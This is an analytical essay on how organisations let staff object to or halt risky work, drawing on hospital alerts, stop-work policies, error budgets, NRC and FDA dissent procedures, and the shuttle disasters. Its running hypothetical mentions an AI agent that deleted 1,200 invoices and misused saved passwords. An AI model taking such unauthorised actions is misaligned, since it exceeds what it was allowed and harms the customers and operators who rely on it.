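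Staff had raised more than 15,000 alerts by about 2010. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that they raised the 50,000th in September 2014 and were averaging 879 a month by the end of that year. Part of this growth came from a broader definition. At first only significant events counted, but from February 2005 anything that affected a patient's safety or well-being did, including an outdated tuna sandwich. If red alerts were still 1 percent of the total in 2014, there were about nine a month. Many alerts also describe something that has already happened, so the total greatly overstates how often staff stopped care.

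The hospital says that liability claims fell by 74 percent between May 2005 and May 2015. During the same period, however, it was also telling patients about errors, apologising and paying for the extra care they needed, so patients may have sued less often even if staff injured just as many of them. The hospital gives no comparison with similar hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Virginia Mason Medical Center took a page out of Toyota's book* reports that the hospital earned 26 consecutive "A" safety grades from an outside evaluator, the Leapfrog Group, and that only 12 US hospitals share this record. The grades reflect the whole hospital, though, so they don't measure what the alerts contributed.

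The alerts also failed badly once. In November 2004, two years after they began, a technician preparing for a procedure on Mary McClinton, 69, filled a syringe from the wrong one of three bowls of clear liquid. The radiologist injected her with antiseptic instead of dye, and she died 19 days later. One of the hospital's doctors said that people had seen the bowls before and wondered whether the arrangement was safe, but had not pursued it. They had a right and a duty to speak up, but they probably had only a vague doubt. The hospital replaced the bowl of antiseptic with swab sticks so that nobody could draw antiseptic into a syringe.

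### Stop-work authority on site

Construction and oil companies usually put the right to stop work in a written policy. JJ White's *Stop Work Authority Roles & Responsibilities*, from an American contractor, is typical. It requires employees and subcontractors to stop work when the situation warrants it, supervisors to honor the request and resolve the problem before work resumes, and every stop to be reported. But *Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for using this authority.

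Such policies can also expose workers to blame. Some employers make workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which lets the employer hold them responsible if they carry on and someone gets hurt. A safety specialist quoted by Safety+Health argues that employers should provide safe work rather than rely on employees to refuse unsafe work, and that frequent stops point to a larger problem. Toyota's attitude differs partly because a pull of the cord may concern a loose screw, whereas a stop on a building site may mean that someone was about to die. *Safe To Start*, a paper on oil and gas work, proposes giving everyone involved in planning a job the authority to question it before it begins.

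*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports one of the few studies in which a researcher watched people decide whether to stop work. The researcher spent three months at a water company and rode along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work. Operators who worked alone handed all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew, and a crew stopped at least one job on more than half of the days observed.

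Hardly any of these stops looked like those safety policies describe. Crews handed a job back because another crew had better tools or more people, because the shift was ending, or because a repair would have cut off many customers' water at dinner time. They told dispatchers what the next crew would need and did not have to justify themselves. Crews regarded handing jobs back as part of doing the work well, and new operators learned from colleagues when to do it.

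Crews rarely stopped work because of a formal checklist. All but one of the crews said that at least one checklist they filled in that day contained an item they could not comply with. Some ticked it anyway, some left it blank, and all carried on, because the next crew would have faced the same problem. The researcher saw only one stop that followed from a checklist requirement, when a crew could not start a job beside a railway without a rail observer. Waiting would make the work safer there, since the company could send an observer.

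Crews also changed their methods without stopping. One crew, looking for a blockage with old equipment, considered handing over the job but instead adjusted its plan to reduce the risk of damaging pipes and continued. Havinga and colleagues did not count such adjustments, so we can't tell from their study exactly how common they are. They found that informal handovers were far more common than formal safety stops at this company. However, they counted any job that a crew considered leaving unfinished, so many of the handovers had little to do with danger.

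Other research supports this, though it relies on workers' accounts. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) found that stopping depends on procedures, colleagues and technical conditions as well as on a worker's willingness. In *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six workers in Western Canada and found that stop work schemes operate differently from how companies advertise them, but six interviews can't establish that they fail in general.

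Havinga and colleagues recommend giving workers another way to get the job done. For a safety reviewer, this might be a standing arrangement to send doubtful products to a second testing team, with two weeks already set aside in the launch schedule. The reviewer could then say "this one needs the longer test", which sounds less like an accusation than "this is unsafe". The company should still record the reason, because a handover that avoids an argument may also leave managers unaware of a recurring hazard.

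### Error budgets

Software teams can halt releases without anyone having to object. Under an error budget, which Google's site reliability engineers popularised, a team agrees in advance how much failure it will tolerate. If failures exceed that amount, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability.

Suppose a team promises that its service will be available 99.9 percent of the time over any 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget is 0.1 percent of that, or 43.2 minutes. The team might use it up like this:

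| Day | What happens | Minutes charged | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The service is down for 12 minutes | 12 | 31.2 |
| 11 | A quarter of requests fail for an hour | 15 | 16.2 |
| 20 | A new release takes the service down for 18 minutes | 18 | −1.8 |

On day 20 the team stops releasing anything except urgent fixes. If nothing else goes wrong, the first outage drops out of the 30-day window on day 33. The team then has 10.2 minutes left and can release new features again.

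Nobody has to persuade an executive on day 20, because the product managers accepted the rule before they knew whose launch it would delay. The budget also discourages excessive caution, because a team that has used only 5 of its 43 minutes by the end of the month can release more often.

But the rule responds only to what the team measures. When the AI agent in the earlier example deleted 1,200 invoices, the service was working normally, so the incident would have used none of the budget. The company could add a separate limit for unauthorised actions, but it would have to think of that before the next incident. An error budget also takes effect after customers have suffered the failures, which is acceptable for a slow web page but much less so for a fault that injures people.

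### Change-approval boards and peer review

Many companies instead send proposed software changes to a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote them. Forsgren, Humble and Kim examined this practice in *Accelerate* (2018), using DORA's State of DevOps surveys. Teams that needed outside approval released less often and took longer to get changes into use and to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. *Accelerate* concludes that outside approval is worse than no approval process, and recommends review by a fellow programmer together with automatic tests that reject bad changes.

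DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests that a board might add risk if its approval is slow, because teams then save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to fail and have worse effects when they do. DORA says its data support this.

These are correlations, so they call for caution. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* argues against boards but notes that companies sometimes create one after a series of failed releases. If companies with fragile software are more likely to have boards, an equal failure rate could mean that the boards are helping. The surveys also measure ordinary failures, so they provide little evidence about whether a board catches the rare release that would do severe damage.

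High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) quotes a review by the UK's financial regulator, which found that boards approved more than 90 percent of major changes and that some rejected none in 2019. High Scalability argues that a board that approves everything is not a control. That goes too far, because teams that expect questions may fix problems before the meeting. Still, a year without a rejection is a good reason to check whether the board ever changes anything.

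Forrester's *The New Change Management* is more moderate. In its research, sending every change to a board was not associated with better availability or fewer failures, but managing changes effectively in general was strongly associated with both. A board that reviewed fewer changes could spend longer on the risky ones. The findings on peer review are a poor guide to risky changes, because a fellow programmer can check a small change in minutes but may share the team's deadline and assumptions about what is safe.

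### Rules agreed beforehand and judgment on the day

An error budget is one kind of release criterion. A company could also decide before testing not to launch the AI agent if it misuses a password more than once in 200 tasks. AI developers' capability thresholds, which call for stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, work on a similar principle.

A rule like this spares the reviewer a confrontation. The engineer reports 3 cases and the limit is 1, so the rule delays the launch. In the threshold model, the reviewer's career penalty for blocking falls because the product team has less reason to take the block personally. The block is also more likely to hold, because an executive who wants to launch has to break a rule the company has already accepted.

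People can get around the rule without breaking it. If the agent's true rate of misuse is 1.5 percent, it has about a 20 percent chance of passing a 200-task test by luck. If the product team may take the test up to three times, stopping when the agent passes, the chance rises to 48 percent, even if nobody improves the agent. The company therefore has to specify the limit, the number of test runs allowed, and who may change the limit. Otherwise the vice-president can raise it to 3 and call the change a correction. One protection is to let changes take effect only from the next product, and only if someone outside the product division agrees.

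Rules also can't cover dangers that nobody foresaw. Virginia Mason had no rule against three bowls of clear liquid, so only a person who felt uneasy could have stopped the procedure. At the water company, by contrast, the rules included requirements that crews thought were impossible to meet, and crews learned to ignore them.

The two approaches work best together. Fixed criteria can set the minimum that every product must meet, and a reviewer can still ask for more testing when something looks wrong. Passing the criteria should not count as proof of safety. If it did, a reviewer with an unexpected concern would have to argue against both the product team and the rule.

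### From 36 seconds to two weeks

The two weeks the reviewer wanted on Monday are more than 30,000 times as long as the average stoppage per cord pull at NUMMI. A worker who pulls the cord unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, and the team leader usually knows within a minute whether the problem was real. With a hundred pulls a day, no single pull damages anyone's reputation. A reviewer who blocks one launch a year may be known for it until the next, and may never learn whether the product was dangerous.

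The water crews' behavior suggests that people become less willing to stop as the consequences of stopping get worse. The crews readily handed over a leaking meter that was only wetting the grass, but felt more pressure to continue when customers had no water. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they kept working. These were the same people, with the same freedom to stop and the same supportive dispatchers. Being used to stopping when little was at stake evidently did not make them indifferent to the consequences when more was.

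A company can make some launches easier to stop by dividing them into stages. If a fault injures one user in 10,000, a company that first releases the product to 10,000 people has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one injury. On average, one person gets hurt before the next stage, compared with 100 in a launch to a million people. Pausing between stages is also less embarrassing than cancelling an announced launch. With a first stage of only 1,000 people, however, the chance of seeing an injury is about 10 percent, so a first stage without injuries would be weak evidence of safety. Staging also works only if injuries appear quickly and someone connects them with the product.

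Routine stopping cannot help with a decision that nobody can undo. A company can withdraw an online agent within minutes, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. When a release can't be reversed, the reviewer has to object beforehand, when a delay is expensive and the evidence may still be no better than 3 cases in 200.

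## Regulators' records: how often formal dissent is used and what it changes

Safety regulators also make decisions that are hard to reverse, and some have formal rules for staff who want to object beforehand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such rules since 1980, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*. It now has two procedures, one for drafts and one for settled positions. As a public agency, it has released more about them than most companies would. Its records show how often staff object and how they expect to be treated afterward, but it is much harder to find out how often an objection changes a decision.

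### Refusing to sign a draft

Before the NRC issues a document such as an inspection report, each person assigned to review it has to sign. Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin’ at the NRC*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gives the example of a report on the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina, which ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed. A reviewer who disagrees with a draft, and can't settle the matter by talking to colleagues, can file a non-concurrence. The NRC form takes the objection through these steps:

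1. The reviewer writes down the objection.
2. The reviewer's immediate supervisor adds a personal view of it.
3. The agency evaluates the objection and records its final position and the outcome.
4. The form stays attached to the draft as it moves up through the managers who have to approve it.

At the end of the process, the reviewer ticks a box on a form published as NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*. The choices include agreeing to the document, continuing to object, and accepting some of the changes but still objecting. The reviewer can also ask for the record to be public or non-public.

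A manager can therefore issue a document while the objection still stands, although a non-concurrence obliges someone to answer and normally delays the decision. Harrison notes that in 2018 the rules let a manager sign before the evaluation was complete if there was a "compelling reason", and recommended that the manager should first have to consult the Office of Enforcement, which runs both procedures.

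If the company in the Monday meeting had this procedure, the safety reviewer could refuse to sign and explain that the drop from 3 cases to 1 proved very little. The vice-president would have to see a written reply before approving the launch, but could still approve it. Everyone would know who objected, because the reviewer's name would be on the document. Harrison concludes that confidentiality is not practical for non-concurrences.

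### Challenging a settled position

Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. NRC (2023) sets out the main stages in a directive that predates the latest reform:

1. The person discusses the disagreement informally and, if that fails, files the opinion. Another manager can act as a stand-in for someone who wants to remain anonymous.
2. The Office of Enforcement assigns the case to the head of an office or region, or to a deputy, who will make the decision.
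3. A panel of employees who know the subject reviews the objection and makes recommendations.
4. The decision maker considers the panel's report, gives the person a written decision with reasons, and sets dates for any follow-up.
5. The person can appeal to the executive director for operations, or to the Commission itself if the office concerned reports directly to it.

The directive set a goal of 135 business days for a decision and 77 more for an appeal, a total of 212 business days, or about ten months. Managers were supposed to act sooner if an objection appeared to involve an immediate danger to the public.

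The panel hears the objection outside the dissenter's own chain of command, but it only advises. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, a panel had at least three members, and the dissenter could nominate one. The group complains that this prevents the dissenter's sympathisers from having a majority, but the complaint seems weak because a panel that the dissenter controlled would not be impartial either. The choice of decision maker is more open to criticism. In a 2017 dispute over requests that the NRC had approved for a plant's owner, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation made the final decision. Someone in that position knows the subject well, but may also have a stake in defending what the agency has already approved.

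### Ten cases a year

NRC staff filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and 2014, or two or three a year. By 2014 the agency had decided 24 of them, and one submitter had withdrawn. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff now use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Staff therefore dissent formally on well under 1% of decisions.

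In 2012 the NRC had about 3,755 employees. At ten cases a year across the agency, an office of 100 people would have one roughly every four years. Most staff therefore know the procedures only through training and office gossip, and one colleague's bad experience may shape what many people believe about the procedures.

As with blocked releases, a low count of formal dissents could mean that staff settle most disagreements early or that they are afraid to object. It would help to know what happened in the cases staff did file.

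### Did the objections change anything?

The count of 24 decisions does not include how many favored the dissenter. For years the agency's records made that hard to work out. In 2010, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended finding every non-concurrence form filed so far and storing them in one place. Eight years later, Harrison could use the tracking systems to confirm complaints that cases took too long, but the systems held no data on other complaints, such as that reviews were biased or superficial. Harrison recommended recording which cases had "made a positive difference".

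The closest thing to an outcome measure is an NRC survey of the 12 people who had submitted differing professional opinions and still worked at the agency. Of the nine who replied, all said that managers had heard their views, seven said that the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award.

Seven out of nine is encouraging, but the survey left out everyone who had quit or retired, and they may have been less satisfied. "Added value" is also vague. It could mean that the agency reversed its decision, or only that it explained the same decision more carefully.

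An objection can also succeed in part, which is why the non-concurrence form has a box for people who accept some of the changes but still object. For example, the vice-president might reject the reviewer's objection to a Thursday launch but remove the AI agent's access to saved passwords, which would prevent the most likely harm. A useful record would therefore distinguish at least four outcomes: no change, a better explanation, a new condition or safeguard, and a different decision.

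Harrison found broad agreement among the people interviewed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if no filing ever changed a decision, because staff should be able to state their views and get an answer. That is a respectable reason to keep them, but it does not show that they make reactors safer. A dissenter who expects to change nothing also has little reason to take a personal risk.

### How many staff would object?

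The NRC wrote that only 15 percent of its employees would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) claims that only 15 percent would be willing.

The surveys support the NRC. An internal study of reprisals, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reproduces the 2015 staff survey, in which about 62 percent of respondents were willing to use the procedures. Sixteen percent were unwilling to file a differing professional opinion, 13 percent were unwilling to file a non-concurrence, and most of the rest were unsure. Lochbaum's 2015 post for the Union of Concerned Scientists correctly reports that in 2012, 69 percent were willing to use the program and 15 percent would not. The group's 2017 page apparently reversed the figure.

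Nonresponse to the survey can't explain the difference. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) reports a 70 percent response rate. Even if every employee who did not respond was unwilling, about 43 percent of all staff would still have been willing, nearly three times the group's figure.

The 2012 results below come from Lochbaum and from the *2012 Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2012), a briefing by Towers Watson, which ran the survey.

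| Answer | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to use the formal procedures | 69% | About 62% |
| Unwilling to file a differing professional opinion | 15% | 16% |
| Had heard of someone who got a negative reaction from a supervisor for disagreeing | About 27% | 20% |
| Believed that staff could take the truth up the chain of command without reprisal | 61% | 64% |
| Response rate | 79% | 70% |

Willingness fell by about seven points while unwillingness barely changed, so mainly more people became unsure, possibly because few have any experience of the procedures. It is also easier to say in a survey that one would object "in appropriate circumstances" than to object when a supervisor is waiting for a signature.

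In 2015, 82 percent of the unwilling employees, or roughly one in eight employees overall, said they feared negative consequences. They could select several reasons, including a belief that managers would not consider their concerns fairly, so fear was not necessarily the only obstacle. The survey did not ask unsure respondents for their reasons, although they outnumbered the unwilling and may be easier to persuade.

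The question about negative reactions is hard to interpret because many people may have heard about the same incident. The drop from 27 to 20 percent could mean that fewer people suffered for disagreeing, or that fewer people were still talking about one notorious case.

The text of the reprisal study reports that about a third of staff in 2015 believed that using the procedures harmed careers, but this number also looks doubtful. In 2012, according to the NRC, 18 percent had worried about this and 46 percent had been unsure. A near doubling would be surprising when the answers about reprisal and negative reactions had improved. The survey asked people whether they agreed that the procedures had "no negative effect" on careers, so the third may be the people who saw no harm, in which case the NRC made the same kind of mistake as its critics.

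The atmosphere at the NRC improved over a longer period. In 1994 only 25 percent of staff thought the climate for filing a formal differing opinion was favorable, and some called filing one "suicidal to your career". The share who felt it was safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, though the reprisal study found no significant change after 2009.

Lochbaum argues that the NRC would not accept such survey results from the companies it regulates. In 2002 workers found severe damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant. The NRC kept the reactor shut until 2004, partly because the owner had not yet repaired its safety culture. In a survey there, 70 percent of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, almost the same as the 69 percent of NRC staff who would use the formal procedures. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because filing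 a formal objection takes more courage than mentioning a concern to a manager. The NRC was also responding to a badly damaged reactor, not just a survey. Still, Lochbaum reasonably points out that nobody had the power to make the NRC improve its own results before continuing its work.

### What happened to the people who objected

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that three quarters of people who had filed non-concurrences said they received poor performance reviews afterward. Sixty-three percent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 percent thought managers had passed them over for promotion. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before it decided.

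These percentages may describe very few people. Six, five and two people out of eight would produce the first three figures, but a group of eight can't produce 32 percent, so that answer may come from a larger group. If only people who had already reported some harm answered the other questions, that would greatly change what those percentages mean.

Performance ratings give a partial check on these perceptions. Government Executive reports that the inspector general substantiated several claims of poor reviews. The reprisal study reports more narrowly that in several cases an employee's rating fell in the period right after a non-concurrence, but the inspector general could not establish that the objection was the reason. Some ratings would have fallen anyway, so a comparison with similar employees who had not objected would show whether objectors' ratings fell unusually often.

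Staff who filed differing professional opinions seem to have fared better, although the evidence is even thinner. The NRC blacked out their answers when it released the reprisal study, saying the small numbers could identify people. Lochbaum (2018) published a leaked copy of the page with those answers in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The 2013 results included percentages such as 11 and 22, which fit one or two people out of nine. In 2016, 100 percent of respondents reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one respondent, since every answer on the page was either 0 or 100 percent.

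Official complaints were rare. The study's best estimate was five reports of reprisal in three years, but it gave reasons to doubt that this captured the problem. No office collected all the complaints, and employees might not trust the people who would investigate them. For instance, a complaint could end up with the managers it was about. On the other hand, the count might include the same complaint more than once.

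Lochbaum concludes that the NRC had a chilled work environment. This is hard to dispute under the agency's own definition, which requires only that several people perceive a risk of reprisal. The study itself did not go that far, because it found the data inconclusive on whether reprisal was widespread. The agency distanced itself further in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, calling the study "not a consensus product".

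The agency nevertheless adopted seven of the study's nine ideas, including training, a survey question about reprisals and a neutral way to investigate complaints. It left out an annual award and a panel to examine proposed personnel actions, such as a transfer or a lower rating, before they took effect. By 2023 its directive also referred staff to a policy on retaliation for raising safety concerns.

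That panel might have been the most useful of the nine, because it would have acted before any harm was done. It could ask a manager to justify a low rating for a recent objector before the rating became final. It would also cost little to run, since only about ten people a year file a formal objection. Some members of the group that advised on the study thought it unnecessary or inappropriate. The panel might also make managers hesitate to give an honest rating to a poor performer who had recently filed an objection.

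### Better answers or faster ones

For the 2018 review, Harrison gathered more than 400 complaints about the two procedures from interviews, written comments and earlier assessments. People who had filed objections mostly worried about effectiveness, meaning whether the process was fair, independent and likely to improve the decision. Managers who decided the cases mostly worried about efficiency, especially the hours each case took. Harrison said the biggest challenge of the project was making the procedures work better while using less staff time.

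Each group complained about the burden it bore. Managers see a panel of experts taken away from other work for months, perhaps over an issue the agency has already examined. Dissenters have taken a personal risk by filing and want a serious answer.

As a compromise, Harrison proposed letting anyone object but spending less time on minor cases. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepted non-concurrences only for serious operational or legal concerns or substantial flaws in the process, but senior NRC managers rejected such a limit. Harrison instead suggested that a manager could dismiss a repeated objection without a panel if it contained no new information and the earlier review had been thorough. Harrison expected the greatest benefit from someone skilled at resolving conflict, such as an ombudsman, who could coach both sides and later find out how the dissenter had been treated.

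### The 2026 reform

In March 2026 the NRC announced much shorter deadlines. Non-concurrences had historically taken 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15, depending on the importance of the issue. For differing professional opinions, the target drops from 135 business days, which the agency did not always meet, to between 11 and 21.

The agency expects three measures to save time. A new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance for safety, so that serious ones get more resources. Staff check whether the NRC has already dealt with the same issue. The people assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs. Two trial runs, both non-concurrences, took an average of 7.5 business days.

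There is a good case for a faster process. A 59-day process holds up a document for about 12 weeks, which gives colleagues a strong reason to resent the person who started it. A two- or three-week process is closer to what the reviewer in the Monday meeting wanted, and might make objecting less damaging to a career. Speed can also improve safety directly, because if a differing professional opinion identifies a real fault at a running plant, a faster decision means the fault lasts for less time.

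Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". King also said that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. Having people work on one case full time can shorten a review without reducing the hours spent on it, which supports that claim.

The screening tool is riskier because people often object when they think their colleagues have underestimated a danger. If those colleagues' view determines the ranking, the objection will get only a brief review because they consider the danger minor. The AI agent's product team, for example, would probably rank 1 unauthorised password use in 200 tasks as minor. It would be safer to let the dissenter appeal the ranking to someone outside the team that wrote the document.

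Short deadlines can also limit what a reviewer can find out. Fifteen business days may be enough to check a calculation but not to run a new test or obtain plant records. Two trial runs can't show how the agency will handle a difficult case, and neither tested the longer procedure with a panel.

The reasons for the reform may also affect how staff see it. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to keep the effect of differing opinions on its schedules in proportion to their importance for safety, and a presidential order called for a more efficient agency. An employee who hears mainly about schedules may decide that managers would prefer no objections at all, even if the new procedure is fairer than the old one.

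The NRC cannot tell from average processing time whether the reform has worked, because the quickest way to finish a case is to dismiss it. It could compare the share of objections that led to a change before the reform with the share after it. But if that share fell from 40 to 20 percent, the agency would need about 80 cases under each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, which would take eight years at ten cases a year. It could learn sooner by asking a second panel to re-examine some of the dismissed objections without a deadline, much as the engineers in Gujarat re-checked a sample of pollution readings.

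### Disagreement among drug reviewers

The US drug regulator, the FDA, has a formal dissent procedure too. Harrison reports that a manager who rejected the recommendation in a formal case had to explain why in a memo, and that staff survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions more visible. But much disagreement never becomes a formal case and appears only in the written reviews by the doctors, statisticians and other specialists who assess a new drug. The FDA publishes many of these reviews after it approves a drug, so researchers can look for disagreement in them and see what later happened to the drug.

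Records of disagreement among FDA reviewers could help show whether reviewers object to the right drugs, but they would be hard to interpret. Reviewers may disagree about a dose or the wording of a warning while all supporting approval, so a count of approved drugs with recorded disagreement would overstate how many the FDA approved despite an objection to approval itself.

After approval, 16 of the 42 drugs with disagreement (38.1 percent) were the subject of a safety action, compared with 82 of the 132 others (62.1 percent). One might expect the reverse if reviewers tend to object to the right drugs. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few disputed drugs, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 percentage points.

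A low number of later safety actions, such as new warnings, could also have explanations that give the review process less credit. A drug that already has a boxed warning can't receive its first one later, so it may have fewer safety actions without being any safer. Doctors may also prescribe it less, in which case fewer patients are exposed and rare side effects take longer to appear. If disputed drugs treat different diseases from the others, that difference could explain the low number even if the disagreement had no effect.

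A sample of approved drugs also leaves out any that the FDA rejected after reviewers objected, which can make the sample misleading. Suppose reviewers dispute 60 drugs, of which 30 are dangerous. Managers reject 28 of the dangerous drugs and approve the other 32 disputed drugs, 2 of which are dangerous. They also approve 100 undisputed drugs, 10 of which are dangerous.

| | Drugs reviewed | Dangerous | Drugs approved | Dangerous among those approved |
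|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 60 | 50% | 32 | 6% |
| Undisputed | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |

The disputed drugs were five times as likely to be dangerous, but the objections kept nearly all the dangerous ones off the market. Among the approved drugs, the disputed ones were therefore safer, and someone who saw only those approved might conclude that the reviewers had objected to the wrong drugs.

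A comparison of approved drugs alone therefore can't show whether reviewers object to the right ones. A better study would include rejected drugs, separate objections to approval from disputes about doses and labels, and count the patients who took each drug. Even then, nobody would know for certain what harm a rejected drug would have done, but researchers could compare the evidence available about it at the time.

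### Approvals just before a deadline

A reviewer may also face deadline pressure, even if nobody threatens their career. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has committed to deciding most applications by set dates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data in a published reply, so the finding remains contested.

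If the pattern is real, haste is the obvious explanation. A reviewer with an unanswered question and one week left may let it go. But difficult applications also take longer, so they may bunch up before the deadline even if nobody rushes. Drugs approved soon after a deadline help separate the two explanations. They took even longer to review, so if difficulty alone explained the pattern, they should have at least as many problems as drugs approved just before it.

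The NRC's new targets could create similar pressure, since whoever handles an objection now has two to four weeks to answer it. The 2023 directive allowed decision makers to request more time for a differing professional opinion, and that option matters more with a deadline of 21 days than with one of 135. The agency could also publish how long each case took and how it ended. If dismissals clustered on the last permitted day, that would be a reason to review those cases.

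## Accident investigations: dissent in launch and aircraft reviews

Accident investigators can often trace what happened to an objection as it moved up through management, because they question witnesses and read emails that an organisation would otherwise keep private. Regulators' records seldom include this detail, though they can show how many people objected. After the losses of two space shuttles, investigators found that managers had expected worried engineers to prove that a flight was unsafe.

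### Challenger and the cold seals

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the joints in each booster and let hot gas escape. Gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, and the joints were forecast to be below 30°F in the morning.

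NASA's booster managers attacked the reasoning, because gas had also leaked past a seal at 75°F. One said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new one, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

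Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Normally, a contractor had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with data that already existed. That night, the discussion of temperature centered on flights with damaged seals. Damage had occurred in both cold and warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission later added the flights without damage:

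| Temperature of the joints | Flights with heat damage to the seals | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. Even this would not have proved that a cold launch would destroy the shuttle, since all four flights had landed safely.

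The officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. NASA's booster managers considered the matter settled at their level and did not pass it on. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam insulation came off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers who studied the film could not tell how badly it had damaged the wing, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit. Managers asked whether there was a formal requirement for the pictures. Without the pictures, the engineers could show only that serious damage was possible. The head of the mission management team ended the effort to get them.

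The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal to request outside images of the shuttle "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it to the managers. Safety staff attended the meetings and said little. Columbia broke up during its return on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven.

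The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. In the Monday meeting, neither the reviewer nor the product team can prove whether the AI agent is still unsafe. The agent will launch on Thursday if the vice-president requires proof of danger to delay it, but the reviewer will get the two weeks if the vice-president requires proof of safety to launch.

### Engineers outside the program's chain of command

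The Columbia board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains to engineers at NASA's Goddard center that the board also wanted headquarters to fund this authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA first proposed a system of "warrant holders" outside the programs, then settled on something closer to what Goddard already had.

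NASA's Administrator delegates technical authority through separate chains for engineering, safety and health, under rules set out in NASA (2024), a directive in effect until December 2025. The technical authorities are paid from outside the program's budget, and managers at their own NASA center sign their appraisals. A program needs their formal agreement before it accepts a remaining safety risk. If people could get hurt, those who would take the risk, or someone representing them, must also consent.

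A technical authority with doubts can withhold agreement without proving that anything is dangerous, so the program has to persuade the authority. Separate pay and appraisals also reduce the reviewer's dependence on the people under review, as paying auditors from a central fund did in Gujarat.

The program's own engineering authority is not fully independent, though, because the program manager has to agree to the appointment and might prefer someone easygoing. If the two later disagree, the manager can also "proceed at risk" while more senior people settle the dispute, as long as the next level of management knows. That makes sense for a reversible design change, but not for a launch, which can't be undone.

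### Taking a dissent to the Administrator

Anyone at NASA can raise a formal dissent, which the agency called a "dissenting opinion" until 2020. According to Hyde and colleagues, an objection has to meet three conditions:

- Someone has already made the decision.
- The dissenter substantively disagrees with it and can give clear reasons.
- The dissenter believes that the decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for more senior managers to review.

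The dissent then goes through roughly these steps:

1. The dissenter tells a technical authority or a manager, who first tries to settle the matter within the project.
2. If that fails, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, the likely consequences, and what they recommend. In an emergency, they can present this orally and write it up later.
3. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that also receives notice.
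4. Management records its decision, sends it to the dissenter and keeps it in the program's files.
5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal one level at a time, as far as the Administrator. The head of a NASA center can ask for a faster route.

This procedure relies on successively more senior people to consider the objection, who have less stake in the original decision but may also know less about the technical problem. It does not require a separate panel to study the objection, whereas the nuclear regulator's procedure for settled positions does.

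Requiring clear reasons brings back part of the old difficulty. Hyde and colleagues describe the process as "data-driven" and expect the dissenter to bring a well-supported argument. Columbia's engineers might have struggled to provide one because they needed photographs that managers would not request. A technical authority's power to withhold agreement is probably more useful in such a case.

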